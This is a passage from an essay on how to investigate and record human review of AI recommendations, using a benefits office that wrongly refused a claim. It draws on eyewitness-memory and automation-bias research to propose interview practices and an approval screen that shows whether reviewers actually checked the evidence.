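The officer's memory can shift too. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (2016) describes a study in which people estimated what would happen on President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union. After the trip, some who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao recalled having thought it likely. An officer could similarly recall doubting the refusal when they had not. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes this memory distortion from the belief that an outcome was inevitable and the belief that one could have foreseen it. An officer who says "I had a bad feeling about that one" could be expressing any of the three.

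The size of the effect is uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined earlier studies and found a small correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. FORRT's replication page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the main comparisons and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures have such similar titles and results that they may not be independent.

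Fear of blame can push the officer's account the other way. In *I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003), players who suffered an extreme loss in a stock market game called it less foreseeable than their opponents or an observer did. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, also found a smaller hindsight bias for negative events among 153 students recalling predictions about their own lives. So the officer may honestly think nobody could have spotted the duplicate, while the supervisor thinks anybody would have.

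### Talking to colleagues

Witnesses often discuss what they saw before an investigator reaches them. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, cites a survey of people who took part in police line-ups. Most had seen the crime with other people present, and over half of these had discussed it with another witness.

Gabbert, Memon and Allan tested how such conversations affect memory in *Memory conformity*. The two people in each pair watched different videos of the same event, and each video showed items missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed the event before everyone recalled it alone. Of the witnesses who had discussed it, 71% mistakenly recalled items they had picked up in the discussion. This figure is the share of witnesses who made the error, not the share of recalled items that came from a partner.

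Wright and colleagues give three reasons why a witness might adopt someone else's error. The witness may not want to disagree, may think the other person is more likely to be right, or may come to remember seeing what they only heard. They describe how three employees saw Timothy McVeigh rent the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two at first thought he had been alone. After talking to the third, who was more confident and recalled an accomplice, they came to believe there had been one. The FBI now thinks the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who rented a truck the next day.

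Asking witnesses where a detail came from catches only some of these errors. In a later experiment by Gabbert's team, participants circled anything in their account that they remembered hearing from the other witness but not seeing for themselves. They circled about half of the errors they had adopted and claimed to remember the rest from the event.

In the benefits office, a colleague's remark can make it easier for the officer to recall opening the payslips ("we always open the payslips") or having a doubt ("I never trusted that system"). The colleague's standing probably matters. In another experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, students who had picked the wrong person from a line-up became more certain after hearing that 97% of police officers had made the same choice than after hearing that 4% had, but the level of agreement among schoolchildren did not affect their certainty.

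Conversation also reduces the value of a second witness. In the earlier example of an officer with a weak memory and a strong routine, a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Suppose a colleague at the next desk also says the officer opened the payslips, and this report has the same ratio. Two independent reports would raise the probability that the officer checked from 50% to 75%. If the colleague is only repeating what the officer said at lunch, the probability stays at 64%, the same as with the officer's answer alone.

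### Reading the timeline and hearing the question

An incident timeline can give the officer material for a false memory. Suppose it contains the entry "14:10: payslips reviewed, duplicate missed", which somebody inferred from a page view. An officer who never opened the scans now knows that there were three of them, for $900 each, and that two were identical. If they describe these details in an interview, they will sound as though they had looked at the scans. Such details are evidence of a check only if the officer could not have learned them afterwards.

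A question can supply false information in the same way. Psychologists call the resulting distortion the misinformation effect. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) reports two experiments. In the first, 45 students watched seven films of traffic accidents and were asked how fast the cars had been going, with only the verb in the question varied. Students who heard that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The verb may have changed what they remembered, or only which number they chose when unsure.

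The second experiment tried to separate these explanations. After a film of another accident, 50 students answered the question with "smashed", 50 answered it with "hit", and 50 received no question about speed. A week later, all 150 had to say whether they had seen any broken glass, although there was none:

| Earlier question | Said they saw broken glass |
|---|---|
| "Smashed" | 16 of 50 (32%) |
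| "Hit" | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| No question about speed | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The difference of 18 percentage points between the two verbs has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 34 points, so its size is very uncertain. Most students in the "smashed" group did not report glass. Students could answer only "yes" or "no", so some may have inferred the glass without remembering it. But an investigator who hears "yes" cannot tell an inference from a memory, and the wording of the earlier question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If everyone who had seen glass would report it, and the investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that a witness had seen it, a "yes" would raise that estimate to 89% after no leading question but only to 76% after "smashed".

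"What did you notice when you compared the payslips?" presupposes that the officer compared them, much as "smashed" presupposes a violent collision. "Why did you skip the payslips?" presupposes that they didn't. "What, if anything, did you do with the documents in this file?" leaves both possibilities open. A question about doubts can be just as leading, because an officer asked when they first became suspicious may search for a moment of suspicion and find one.

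### Hearing how well one did

Interviewers can also change an account by reacting to it. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked mock witnesses to identify a culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. They told some witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person, and told the rest nothing. According to *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, by Wells, Olson and Charman, praise made these witnesses recall having been more certain when they chose, and contradiction made them recall having been less certain. This is called the post-identification feedback effect.

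Witnesses who receive confirming feedback become more confident and also recall having had a better view of the culprit and paid closer attention, although the feedback came too late to affect either. Across studies, the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* puts the effect at 0.98 standard deviations for certainty and 0.48 for attention. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, cites an analysis in which 29% of mistaken witnesses who had received feedback reported confidence of at least 80%, compared with 6% of those who had not. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 witnesses of real crimes in the UK.

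Wells and Bradfield thought that witnesses form only a weak memory of how carefully they looked, and later infer how careful they were from the result. A witness who believes they picked the right person concludes that they must have had a good view. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of files without complaint could similarly conclude that their checks must have been thorough.

After a failure, though, the reviewer hears that the output they approved was wrong. The closest match in the line-up studies is disconfirming feedback, and the evidence for its effect is weaker. Wells and colleagues tested 253 mistaken witnesses and found that confirming feedback distorted their accounts but disconfirming feedback did not, even when the feedback or the questions were delayed by 48 hours. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) also reports smaller effects when comparing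 disconfirming feedback with none. So hearing that the AI was wrong may distort the officer's account less than a friendly remark from the supervisor, such as "the log shows you had the payslips open for three minutes". That remark would be confirming feedback even if the officer had spent those three minutes on the phone and checked nothing.

Feedback can also make a mistaken witness as convincing as an accurate one. In a 2014 experiment that Smalarz describes, people watched recorded testimony and decided whom to believe. They believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of both when the witnesses had been praised.

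Early statements may protect an account, but the results conflict. Wells and Bradfield had witnesses think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before any feedback, and the effect of feedback largely disappeared. Smalarz recorded witnesses' answers before feedback and showed the recordings to some of the people judging the witnesses. The recordings did not help, but feedback had not impaired those people's judgements in that experiment, so there was little to correct.

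### Which way the pressures push

By the time of the interview, several influences may have acted on the officer at once:

| Influence | Effect on a claim to have checked | Effect on a claim to have doubted the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the AI was wrong | Could go either way: details of the error can feel familiar, but the failure suggests that nobody checked | More likely |
| Reading a timeline that lists a review | More likely, and more detailed | More likely if the timeline lists warning signs |
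| Talking to colleagues | Moves towards what they say they did | Moves towards what they say they thought |
| Fear of blame | More likely | Less likely, unless the officer says they reported the doubt |

These are predictions that nobody seems to have tested on people who review AI outputs. The last row shows why the two claims need separate questions. An officer afraid of discipline has a reason to say "I checked", but little reason to invent a private doubt, because that would mean admitting that they approved the refusal despite it. If they say they told a manager about the doubt, they shift some of the blame to the manager, and a message or meeting note may show whether they did tell them.

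### Getting more detail from a witness

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help police get more information from witnesses without leading questions. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, report everything, even details that seem trivial, recall events in a different order, and describe them from another person's viewpoint. In later versions, the witness does most of the talking and the interviewer bases questions on what the witness has said.

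In a 1985 experiment, people who had watched a film of a violent crime recalled an average of 41.2 correct details in a cognitive interview and 29.4 in a standard police interview. They also made more errors in the cognitive interview, 7.3 compared with 6.1. The cognitive interview therefore produced 40% more correct details and 20% more errors, and the share of details that were correct was slightly higher, at 85% compared with 83%. A 2010 meta-analysis by Memon, Meissner and Fraser found a similar trade-off, with increases of 1.20 standard deviations in correct details and 0.24 in errors.

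The extra errors matter more in the payslip case than these averages suggest. Robbery investigators can check many details against one another, but the supervisor mainly needs one fact, and an officer can easily get it wrong by answering from routine. The instruction to take another person's viewpoint seems especially risky. An officer who imagines what a colleague would have seen that afternoon has to picture themselves at work, and imagining an action can lead people to falsely remember doing it. The supervisor could drop that instruction and keep the request to report everything.

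In 2009, Gabbert, Hope and Fisher introduced the self-administered interview, a booklet based on similar techniques that witnesses fill in by themselves soon after an event. In their experiments, people who used it reported more correct details than people who simply wrote down what they remembered, and those who completed it early recalled more a week later than those who didn't. Later work by the same group suggests that it also makes witnesses less vulnerable to misleading information. As in a cognitive interview, the prompts can draw out wrong details along with correct ones.

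A benefits office could give the officer a one-page version as soon as an appeal arrives, before anybody circulates a timeline. This would take little effort, but it could not restore what the officer had forgotten over the previous six weeks. For many files, the honest answer would be "I don't remember this one", so the form needs a box for it.

### Account first or recording first

Police forces have argued for years about whether officers should watch their body-camera recordings before describing an incident. The Police Executive Research Forum, a US policing organisation, recommended in 2014 that officers be allowed to. Stress can leave an officer's memory of an event incomplete, and a recording can correct mistakes about the street, the order of events or the number of shots. Officers also fear that others will treat an honest discrepancy between memory and video as a lie. The advocacy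 groups Upturn and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued in 2017 that officers should write a report before watching. An officer who has seen the video can fit the account to it, deliberately or not, and nobody can then find out what the officer remembered without it.

Much of the gain in accuracy is possible without viewing the recording first. In a small 2015 study by Dawes and colleagues, officers wrote reports on training scenarios from memory, then corrected them after watching their recordings. The corrected reports were more accurate, and the researchers still had the originals. Viewing first mainly adds protection from an embarrassing first version. An employer could provide that protection by agreeing not to treat a discrepancy alone as dishonesty.

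The recording also does not show what a person noticed. An officer's body camera can show a hand moving towards a pocket, but not whether the officer saw it. Similarly, a log can show that someone opened a payslip, but not what they noticed in it. The person's memory is the only direct source for that, so overwriting it with the log loses evidence that the log cannot replace.

In the earlier example of officers who do all their checking on screen, a log entry for opened payslips raised the probability of a check to 77%. If an officer who has not seen the log also says that they checked, the probability rises to 85%, using the earlier ratio of 1.7. If the officer has seen the log and just agrees with it, the probability stays at 77%. The gain is modest because the officer's memory is weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that errors in memory and in the log are unrelated.

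This suggests an order for the inquiry. The supervisor first identifies the file by name and date, without volunteering the outcome, and asks what the officer has already read or heard about it. The officer then gives a free account in their own words. Next, the supervisor asks which documents they opened, if any, what they thought of the recommendation, and whether they remember this or infer it from their usual routine. The supervisor shows the log only after these questions, and lets the officer add, correct or explain. Both versions stay on record with their dates. An officer who sees that the log has no entry for the payslips may then remember using the paper copies, and the supervisor can look for them.

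The order has exceptions. If the AI system may still be miscounting duplicate payslips, the office should use the log immediately to find other affected applicants and interview staff later. If a staff member recalls nothing in the free account, the supervisor loses little by showing the log early, since it may be the only thing that can prompt a memory.

### Writing the report

The person who writes the report also knows how the case ended. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated a classic demonstration of this bias with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original. If two officers each approve a refusal after reading only the summary, and one of the applicants turns out to have qualified, the officer who handled that case is likely to receive the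 harsher report.

Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. An office could also test what was foreseeable by putting the payslip file among 39 others and giving them to ten officers who do not know the outcome, with the usual four hours to check them. If only three spot the duplicate, the report should not call the duplicate obvious. The test would probably overstate normal performance, because officers who know they are being tested tend to take more care.

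### Negligence without a lie

An officer who sincerely remembers a check that never happened is not lying in the interview, but may still have been negligent in approving the refusal. An inquiry that treats honesty and negligence as one question will either punish an honest witness or excuse a careless approval.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways of following wrong advice. In weak automation bias, a person does not try to verify the advice although contrary evidence is available. In strong automation bias, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the advice anyway. The paper associates the weak form with culpable negligence in high-stakes work, because the person ought to have looked. The fault in the strong form is unjustified deference to the machine.

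As an example of the strong form, they cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Deferring to the AI was therefore not always a mistake, but an inquiry limited to failures would include only the 38 estimates that got worse.

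In the payslip case, an officer who read only the summary shows the weak form. One who noticed that two payslips were identical but assumed the system had allowed for it shows the strong form. The students in the life-support experiments who opened every necessary reading without taking in the contradiction fit neither form well, because they tried to verify the advice and did not knowingly override the evidence.

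The log can help to identify an officer who never opened the scans, but the supervisor depends on the officer's account to tell whether one who did open them missed the duplicate or noticed it and deferred to the computer. Fear of blame may have changed that account, since "I looked and missed it" sounds better than "I did not look" or "I saw it and trusted the computer".

Workload also limits how much blame is fair. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which evidence was technically available but too burdensome to use, such as when the workload was unreasonable. If a proper comparison takes eight minutes, forty refusals take five hours and twenty minutes, but the officer had only four hours. Even a careful officer would have had to skip some files, and the fault would lie largely with whoever set the quota. That defence is weaker if the officer finished the files in one hour and went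 home.

### Reporting in confidence

Some organisations try to learn about errors by promising not to punish the people who report them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known example. NASA runs it, so reports do not go directly to the regulator that could penalise the pilot, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

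The reason to copy this in AI oversight is that the person who skipped a check may be the only one who knows. An officer who approves thirty files without opening a document has no reason to say so if the admission goes on their personnel record. In confidence, they might explain that the queue was too long or that the payslip viewer kept crashing, and the office could fix either problem before the next wrong refusal. Confidentiality also gives officers much less reason to justify themselves, which should make their accounts more accurate.

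There are serious objections to confidential reporting. A person who lost benefits has a legitimate interest in knowing whether anybody read their file, and a confidential report could keep that from them. Protection could also shelter an officer who routinely approves everything. And, as with the pilots' reports of memory failures, confidentiality cannot reveal a false memory that nobody suspects.

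An office could protect reports that staff make about skipped checks before anybody complains, but exclude deliberate falsification and repeated neglect from that protection. It would still have to reopen the affected files, so the report must identify the applicants even if it does not name the officer. After an appeal has exposed a particular refusal, a separate inquiry could use the log and interviews without drawing on the confidential report. This separation may fail in a small office, because everyone knows who handled the file.

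## Designing records that show whether a check took place

The "reviewed and approved" button is almost useless as evidence if officers click it on every file, whether or not they compared the payslips with the recommendation. An entry is useful if officers usually make it after a check and seldom make it without one. Researchers have tested some ways of getting such entries from people reviewing AI output. Other ideas come from studies of eyewitnesses, or of pilots and students using older automation, and nobody seems to have tried them on people reviewing AI output.

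### Confidence before anyone reacts

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson testified with confidence that Ronald Cotton was her rapist. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Thompson had hesitated for nearly five minutes before she first picked out his photograph and said, "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her choice, and her confidence grew. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident when she looked at the photographs.

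Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the court relied on the wrong statement of confidence. From experiments and police field studies, they conclude that adults' confidence at a first identification predicts accuracy well under "pristine" conditions. In these conditions, the line-up has only one suspect, who does not stand out, and the witness knows that the culprit may be absent. The person running the line-up does not know who the suspect is and asks about confidence immediately. Later confidence is much less informative because feedback and rehearsal can inflate it. Witnesses are also poor judges of this influence. In one experiment, most witnesses denied that feedback had affected their answers, but it had affected them as much as it affected those who admitted it.

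Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) agree in *Convicting with confidence?* that low initial confidence is a warning sign, but think that some researchers have oversold high confidence as a sign of accuracy. Those researchers had cited DNA exonerations as evidence that mistaken witnesses start out unsure. Garrett had obtained trial records from 161 of these cases. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, but the police had recorded the whole identification in only four. As a result, nobody can now establish how confident most of the witnesses were at the start.

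Later research has not settled the dispute over how far to trust a witness's high confidence. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes the findings since 2017 as mixed, while *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* supports Wixted and Wells, even for witnesses who had a poor view. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) agree that the first statement is likely to be more informative than one made months later, and warn against assuming that it is useful only under pristine conditions. Researchers can study this question in real cases only if someone wrote down how confident the witness was.

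In the benefits office, the officer would rate how sure they are that a decision is correct as soon as they make it, before they know how the case ends. The rating should come after the officer has looked at the evidence because, according to *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, witnesses' confidence after an identification predicts accuracy, but their forecasts beforehand do not.

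A confidence rating takes seconds to record, but an organisation may still not collect it. In a survey of more than 600 US law enforcement agencies, cited in *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory*, agencies explicitly asked about witnesses' confidence less than a third of the time. Officers can also make the rating worthless by entering 100% on every file, or 70% to protect themselves from blame.

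Confidence may predict accuracy less well in AI review than in a line-up. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people who read AI-written explanations missed more of the AI's errors but remained highly confident. A high confidence rating is therefore weak evidence of a careful check. Ratings are mainly useful as a record of what the officer thought before feedback could change it, though a file with a low rating can also be sent to a colleague.

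### Judging before the AI's answer appears

An officer who has already read "$2,700" may look at the payslips only for confirmation. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, proposes that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people form a judgement first reduced over-reliance on AI. This is direct evidence for the measure from people working with AI, although the researchers measured the benefit to decisions, not to records.

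A judgement recorded before the advice also lets an investigator see what the advice changed. The pathology experts in the experiment first made their own estimates. Without these, researchers could not have told that deferring to the AI had made some estimates worse.

*DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and logs the reviewers' activity. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on a research paper but did not test whether it makes reviewers more careful.

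Working out a claim without the summary takes up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. If an officer needs eight minutes per claim to do this, they can't get through all forty files in one afternoon. Doing it for ten randomly chosen files would leave five minutes and twenty seconds for each of the others, instead of six minutes.

An officer in a hurry could enter a placeholder judgement, wait for the AI's answer and agree with it. The office might notice that the officer's first judgements were no better than guesses, or that the officer nearly always changed them to match the AI's answer.

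### A question that only the payslips can answer

The question that replaces "reviewed" needs to be about something an officer could not copy from the summary, such as the date on each payslip. Typing the same date twice might also make the officer notice the duplicate. A box for the payslip total, the obvious replacement, would fail in this file because an officer who opened all three scans but missed the duplicate would enter $2,700, and so would one who copied the figure from the summary.

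Suppose 95% of officers who read the payslips enter the correct dates, and 5% of those who did not read them also enter the correct dates, by guessing or asking a colleague. Correct dates then have a likelihood ratio of 19 and raise the probability that the officer read the payslips from 50% to 95%. They do not show that the officer added up the amounts, so the officer would also have to enter the total on the screen.

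Nobody seems to have tested such questions on people who review AI output, but the life-support experiments suggest why they might help. If students had been required to enter the nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis, the three who later misreported it might have recorded their mistake while they could still correct it. A general reminder may help less, since adding the word "Verify" to instructions did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulation.

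The question takes less time to answer if the scans are already beside the box. Irons and colleagues tested how the presentation of evidence affects review. Participants judged answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles, and the researchers had planted errors in an average of 30% of the answers. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant passages, and a third read an AI-written explanation.

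People with the passages were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanations were also faster but detected fewer errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm. But the summary in the benefits office also gives reasons for the refusal and may mislead officers in the same way. Selecting passages is also risky because the system may leave out the one that matters. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full source may be better for complex answers.

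Officers could answer a content question without reading the scans themselves, either by sharing answers or by having another AI tool read them. Varying the question between dates, employers' names and payslip numbers would make sharing harder. It would not stop officers from using the tool, so a correct answer would show only that a person or an AI tool had read the payslips.

### Known errors in the queue

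An officer who answers every question correctly may still miss errors. An office can estimate how many by planting files with known errors, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command.

Asking officers how much they trust the system is a poor way to find out whether they check it. In Skitka's experiment, half of the 80 students had an automated aid. Those students underestimated its accuracy, estimating on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions.

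The number of planted errors determines how precise the estimate can be. If the true catch rate is *p* and the office wants a 95% margin of error of *d*, it needs to plant about 1.96²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² errors. For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, the number is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.1², or about 62. A margin of five points would require about 246.

If one in every forty files is planted, a single officer would need 62 afternoons to review 62 planted files. Ten officers would need seven afternoons, and the planted files would take up 2.5% of their time. Smaller tests provide little information about one person. An officer who catches all six planted errors in a test could still have a true catch rate as low as 54%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

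Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem explains this with a formula from research on software reliability:

chance that an error gets through = average AI error rate × average rate at which reviewers miss errors + covariance

The covariance is positive if reviewers tend to miss errors in the same kinds of files where the AI makes them. Suppose half the files are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong on 2% of the easy files and 10% of the hard ones, and officers miss 10% of errors in easy files and 50% in hard ones. Multiplying the averages, 6% and 30%, gives an estimate that 1.8% of all files will contain an error that gets through. The true figure is 2.6%, because most of the AI's errors are in the hard files. If the office planted errors evenly across easy and hard files, officers would catch 70% of them but only 57% of the AI's own.

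The office could reduce this bias by basing planted files on mistakes that appeals had exposed. It would need to use invented applicants and make sure no planted file could produce a real letter. Officers should know that the office plants errors but not where. If they learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps from an odd reference number, they can check those carefully and approve the rest without checking them.

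People may check more after they encounter errors. In the second life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail at the start were less likely to follow its later wrong diagnosis. Planted errors have proved useful for measurement in AI review, but neither Anthropic nor Irons and colleagues tested whether planting them regularly at work makes people check more.

### Repeating a random sample

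An office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. To find others, it could have a second officer make a fresh decision on each case in a random sample of approved refusals. The second officer would not see the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision, because a second check easily loses its independence, as the nurses in Sydney showed.

Instructions to stay neutral may not be enough. Wixted and Wells describe an experiment in which administrators ran a line-up from a script they were supposed to follow exactly. Some of these administrators believed they knew who the culprit was. Witnesses who chose that person reported more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. A second officer should therefore not know whether a file is in the sample because somebody suspects a mistake.

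Wrong refusals may be rare, so a useful sample can take a long time to check. If 1.7% of approved refusals are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 18% chance of containing none. Even if a check found none, the error rate could still be about 3%. Checking 100 files at eight minutes each would take more than 13 hours.

Repeating a decision also cannot show whether the first officer checked anything, because many refusals made without a check are correct. Somebody has to observe the work, for example by watching screen recordings of randomly chosen files. If officers check about half of their files, an observer would need about 97 recordings to estimate the share of files checked to within ten percentage points. The recordings would miss paper copies and phone calls, and officers who know they are being recorded may take more care. Recording does not always have that effect, since nurses in Copenhagen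 ticked items that their teams had not completed while cameras were running.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to changes in the AI system or the work around it. A repeated sample supports systemic oversight. For example, if it turned up several duplicate payslips that the software had counted twice, the office could have the software corrected. There appears to be no published test of how repeated samples or observation affect how carefully people review AI output.

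### A way to say "not checked"

The office's present screen forces an officer who has run out of time to choose between making a false statement and leaving the file unfinished. A "not checked" option would remove that choice. At eight minutes a file, an officer can check 30 refusals in four hours, and could mark the other ten "not checked" for somebody else to review. No refusal marked this way should take effect until a person has checked it.

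The option would also make "checked" more informative. If officers used "not checked" on 80% of the files they had not checked, and marked every checked file correctly, "checked" would have a likelihood ratio of 5. It would raise the estimated probability that a file had been checked from 50% to 83%.

The main drawback is the delay, or the extra staff needed to avoid it. Officers could abuse the option by passing difficult claims to colleagues. Managers could undermine it by praising officers who never use it, and officers would then go back to marking every claim "checked".

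Openness might also spread the habit of not checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated people who learn from one another how to use AI. Verification collapsed when peers could see unverified use, but nearly everyone came to verify when verification was made strongly visible instead. The model is simplified, and nobody has yet matched its results to workplace data, but they suggest that an office should send "not checked" entries to whoever allocates the work rather than display them to the whole team.

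### Whether accountability makes people check

A more detailed record makes it easier to hold an officer to account, which might lead to more checking, but the evidence is mixed. In the 1998 cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, with no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made them check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

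Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested 181 people who were not pilots. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors and checked more. An office that judges officers by how quickly they clear the queue may not get the same benefit. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable.

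These experiments used older kinds of automation. When people chose job applicants with AI, telling them they were responsible for the decision made little difference to how much they checked. Rewards and feedback had a larger effect in an experiment with 450 people, reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The share of faulty AI advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which of them mattered.

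An office can give officers feedback on planted errors straight after the decision, but it can't do this for ordinary refusals because nobody yet knows which are wrong. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment on responsibility for an AI tool's errors, may provide more direct evidence on accountability. It is due to run until December 2027.

### The approval screen, field by field

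The benefits office could replace its single button with the following screen. The example shows the entries of an officer who notices the duplicate payslip:

| Field | Entry | Basis for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and times (automatic) | Officer 12; opened 14:02, decided 14:09 | Ordinary logs |
| Evidence displayed (automatic) | Three payslip scans, beside the form | Tested with AI users by Irons and colleagues |
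| Date and amount of each payslip | 3 March, $900; 3 March, $900; 17 March, $900 | Inferred from the life-support experiments |
| Officer's own finding, before the AI's appears | $1,800, below the limit | Tested with AI users by Buçinca and colleagues |
| AI recommendation (automatic) | Version 2: refuse, $2,700; displayed at 14:07 | Cases of approvals attached to the wrong version |
| What the officer compared | Scans (other options: paper copy, phone call, not checked) | Inferred; only a simulation bears on "not checked" |
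| Decision and conditions | Reject the refusal; ask about the repeated payslip | Cases of conditions missing from approval records |
| Confidence in the decision | 90% | Inferred from eyewitness research |
| Later comments | None; the officer can add dated comments but not change earlier entries | Inferred from eyewitness research |

With these entries, a supervisor could distinguish between three officers who all approved the wrong refusal. One who never opened the scans would have chosen "not checked" or, in most cases, entered wrong dates. One who looked but missed the duplicate would have typed 3 March twice and entered $2,700 as their own finding. One who noticed the duplicate but deferred to the computer would have entered $1,800 but still approved the refusal. On the present screen, the record shows the same click for all three, and the supervisor has to rely on what the officers remember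 six weeks later.

The new record is still open to error and dishonesty. An officer might copy the dates from a colleague's notes, or correctly find $1,800 but then click the wrong button and approve the refusal. The fields suit payslips, so the office would need different questions for a claim that depended on a medical report.

### Speed, surveillance and ritual

Richer records take longer to fill in. If the new entries added 30 seconds to each file, they would use 20 minutes of a four-hour afternoon. An officer who checks would spend some of that time anyway, reading the dates and adding up the amounts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running AI systems that write software, argues that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance. It cites research in which people engaged more when verifying took less effort. Placing the scans beside the form could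 therefore recover part of the 20 minutes, while requiring officers to describe their reasoning at length would probably take more time.

An office could also require the full set of entries only for the decisions where they matter most. Ghanem argues that when there are many actions to approve, checking a sample catches more errors than requiring people to approve each one, but would still require individual approval for actions that are harmful if wrong or hard to undo. Ghanem proposes these criteria for software security and has not tested them. An office that applied them to benefits would require full entries for refusals, since a person may go without food before an appeal succeeds, and would check a sample of the payments it can correct later.

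Surveillance is a harder objection to answer. Detailed entries, planted errors and screen recordings would give managers more ways to rank their staff, and the rankings would often be wrong. Suppose every officer catches 80% of errors on average and is given 20 planted ones. About 9% would catch 13 or fewer by chance alone, so in an office of 30, two or three equally careful people would look careless.

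Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with the machine's known error rate, but this has the same weakness over short periods. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 files. The office could report catch rates only for whole teams, delete recordings once an observer has counted the checks, and open an individual's entries only after an appeal or with evidence of repeated neglect. These limits would make it harder to identify an officer who approves everything, and they would work only if managers kept to them.

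Reviewers could come to fill in the new fields as automatically as they clicked the old button. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that oversight can turn into a "procedural checkpoint" that preserves accountability in name only. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a complete set of entries does not show either.

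The office could find out by trying both screens. It would plant errors in the ordinary queue and randomly assign each one, along with the real files around it, to the old screen or the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would need about 82 planted errors on each screen. Ten officers who each received one planted error an afternoon would get through both sets in 17 afternoons. Some might carry habits from the new screen to the old one, which would hide part of any improvement, so a larger office could instead assign each team to a single screen. If officers filled in every field but caught no more errors, the office would do better to remove the fields and let officers spend that time checking.
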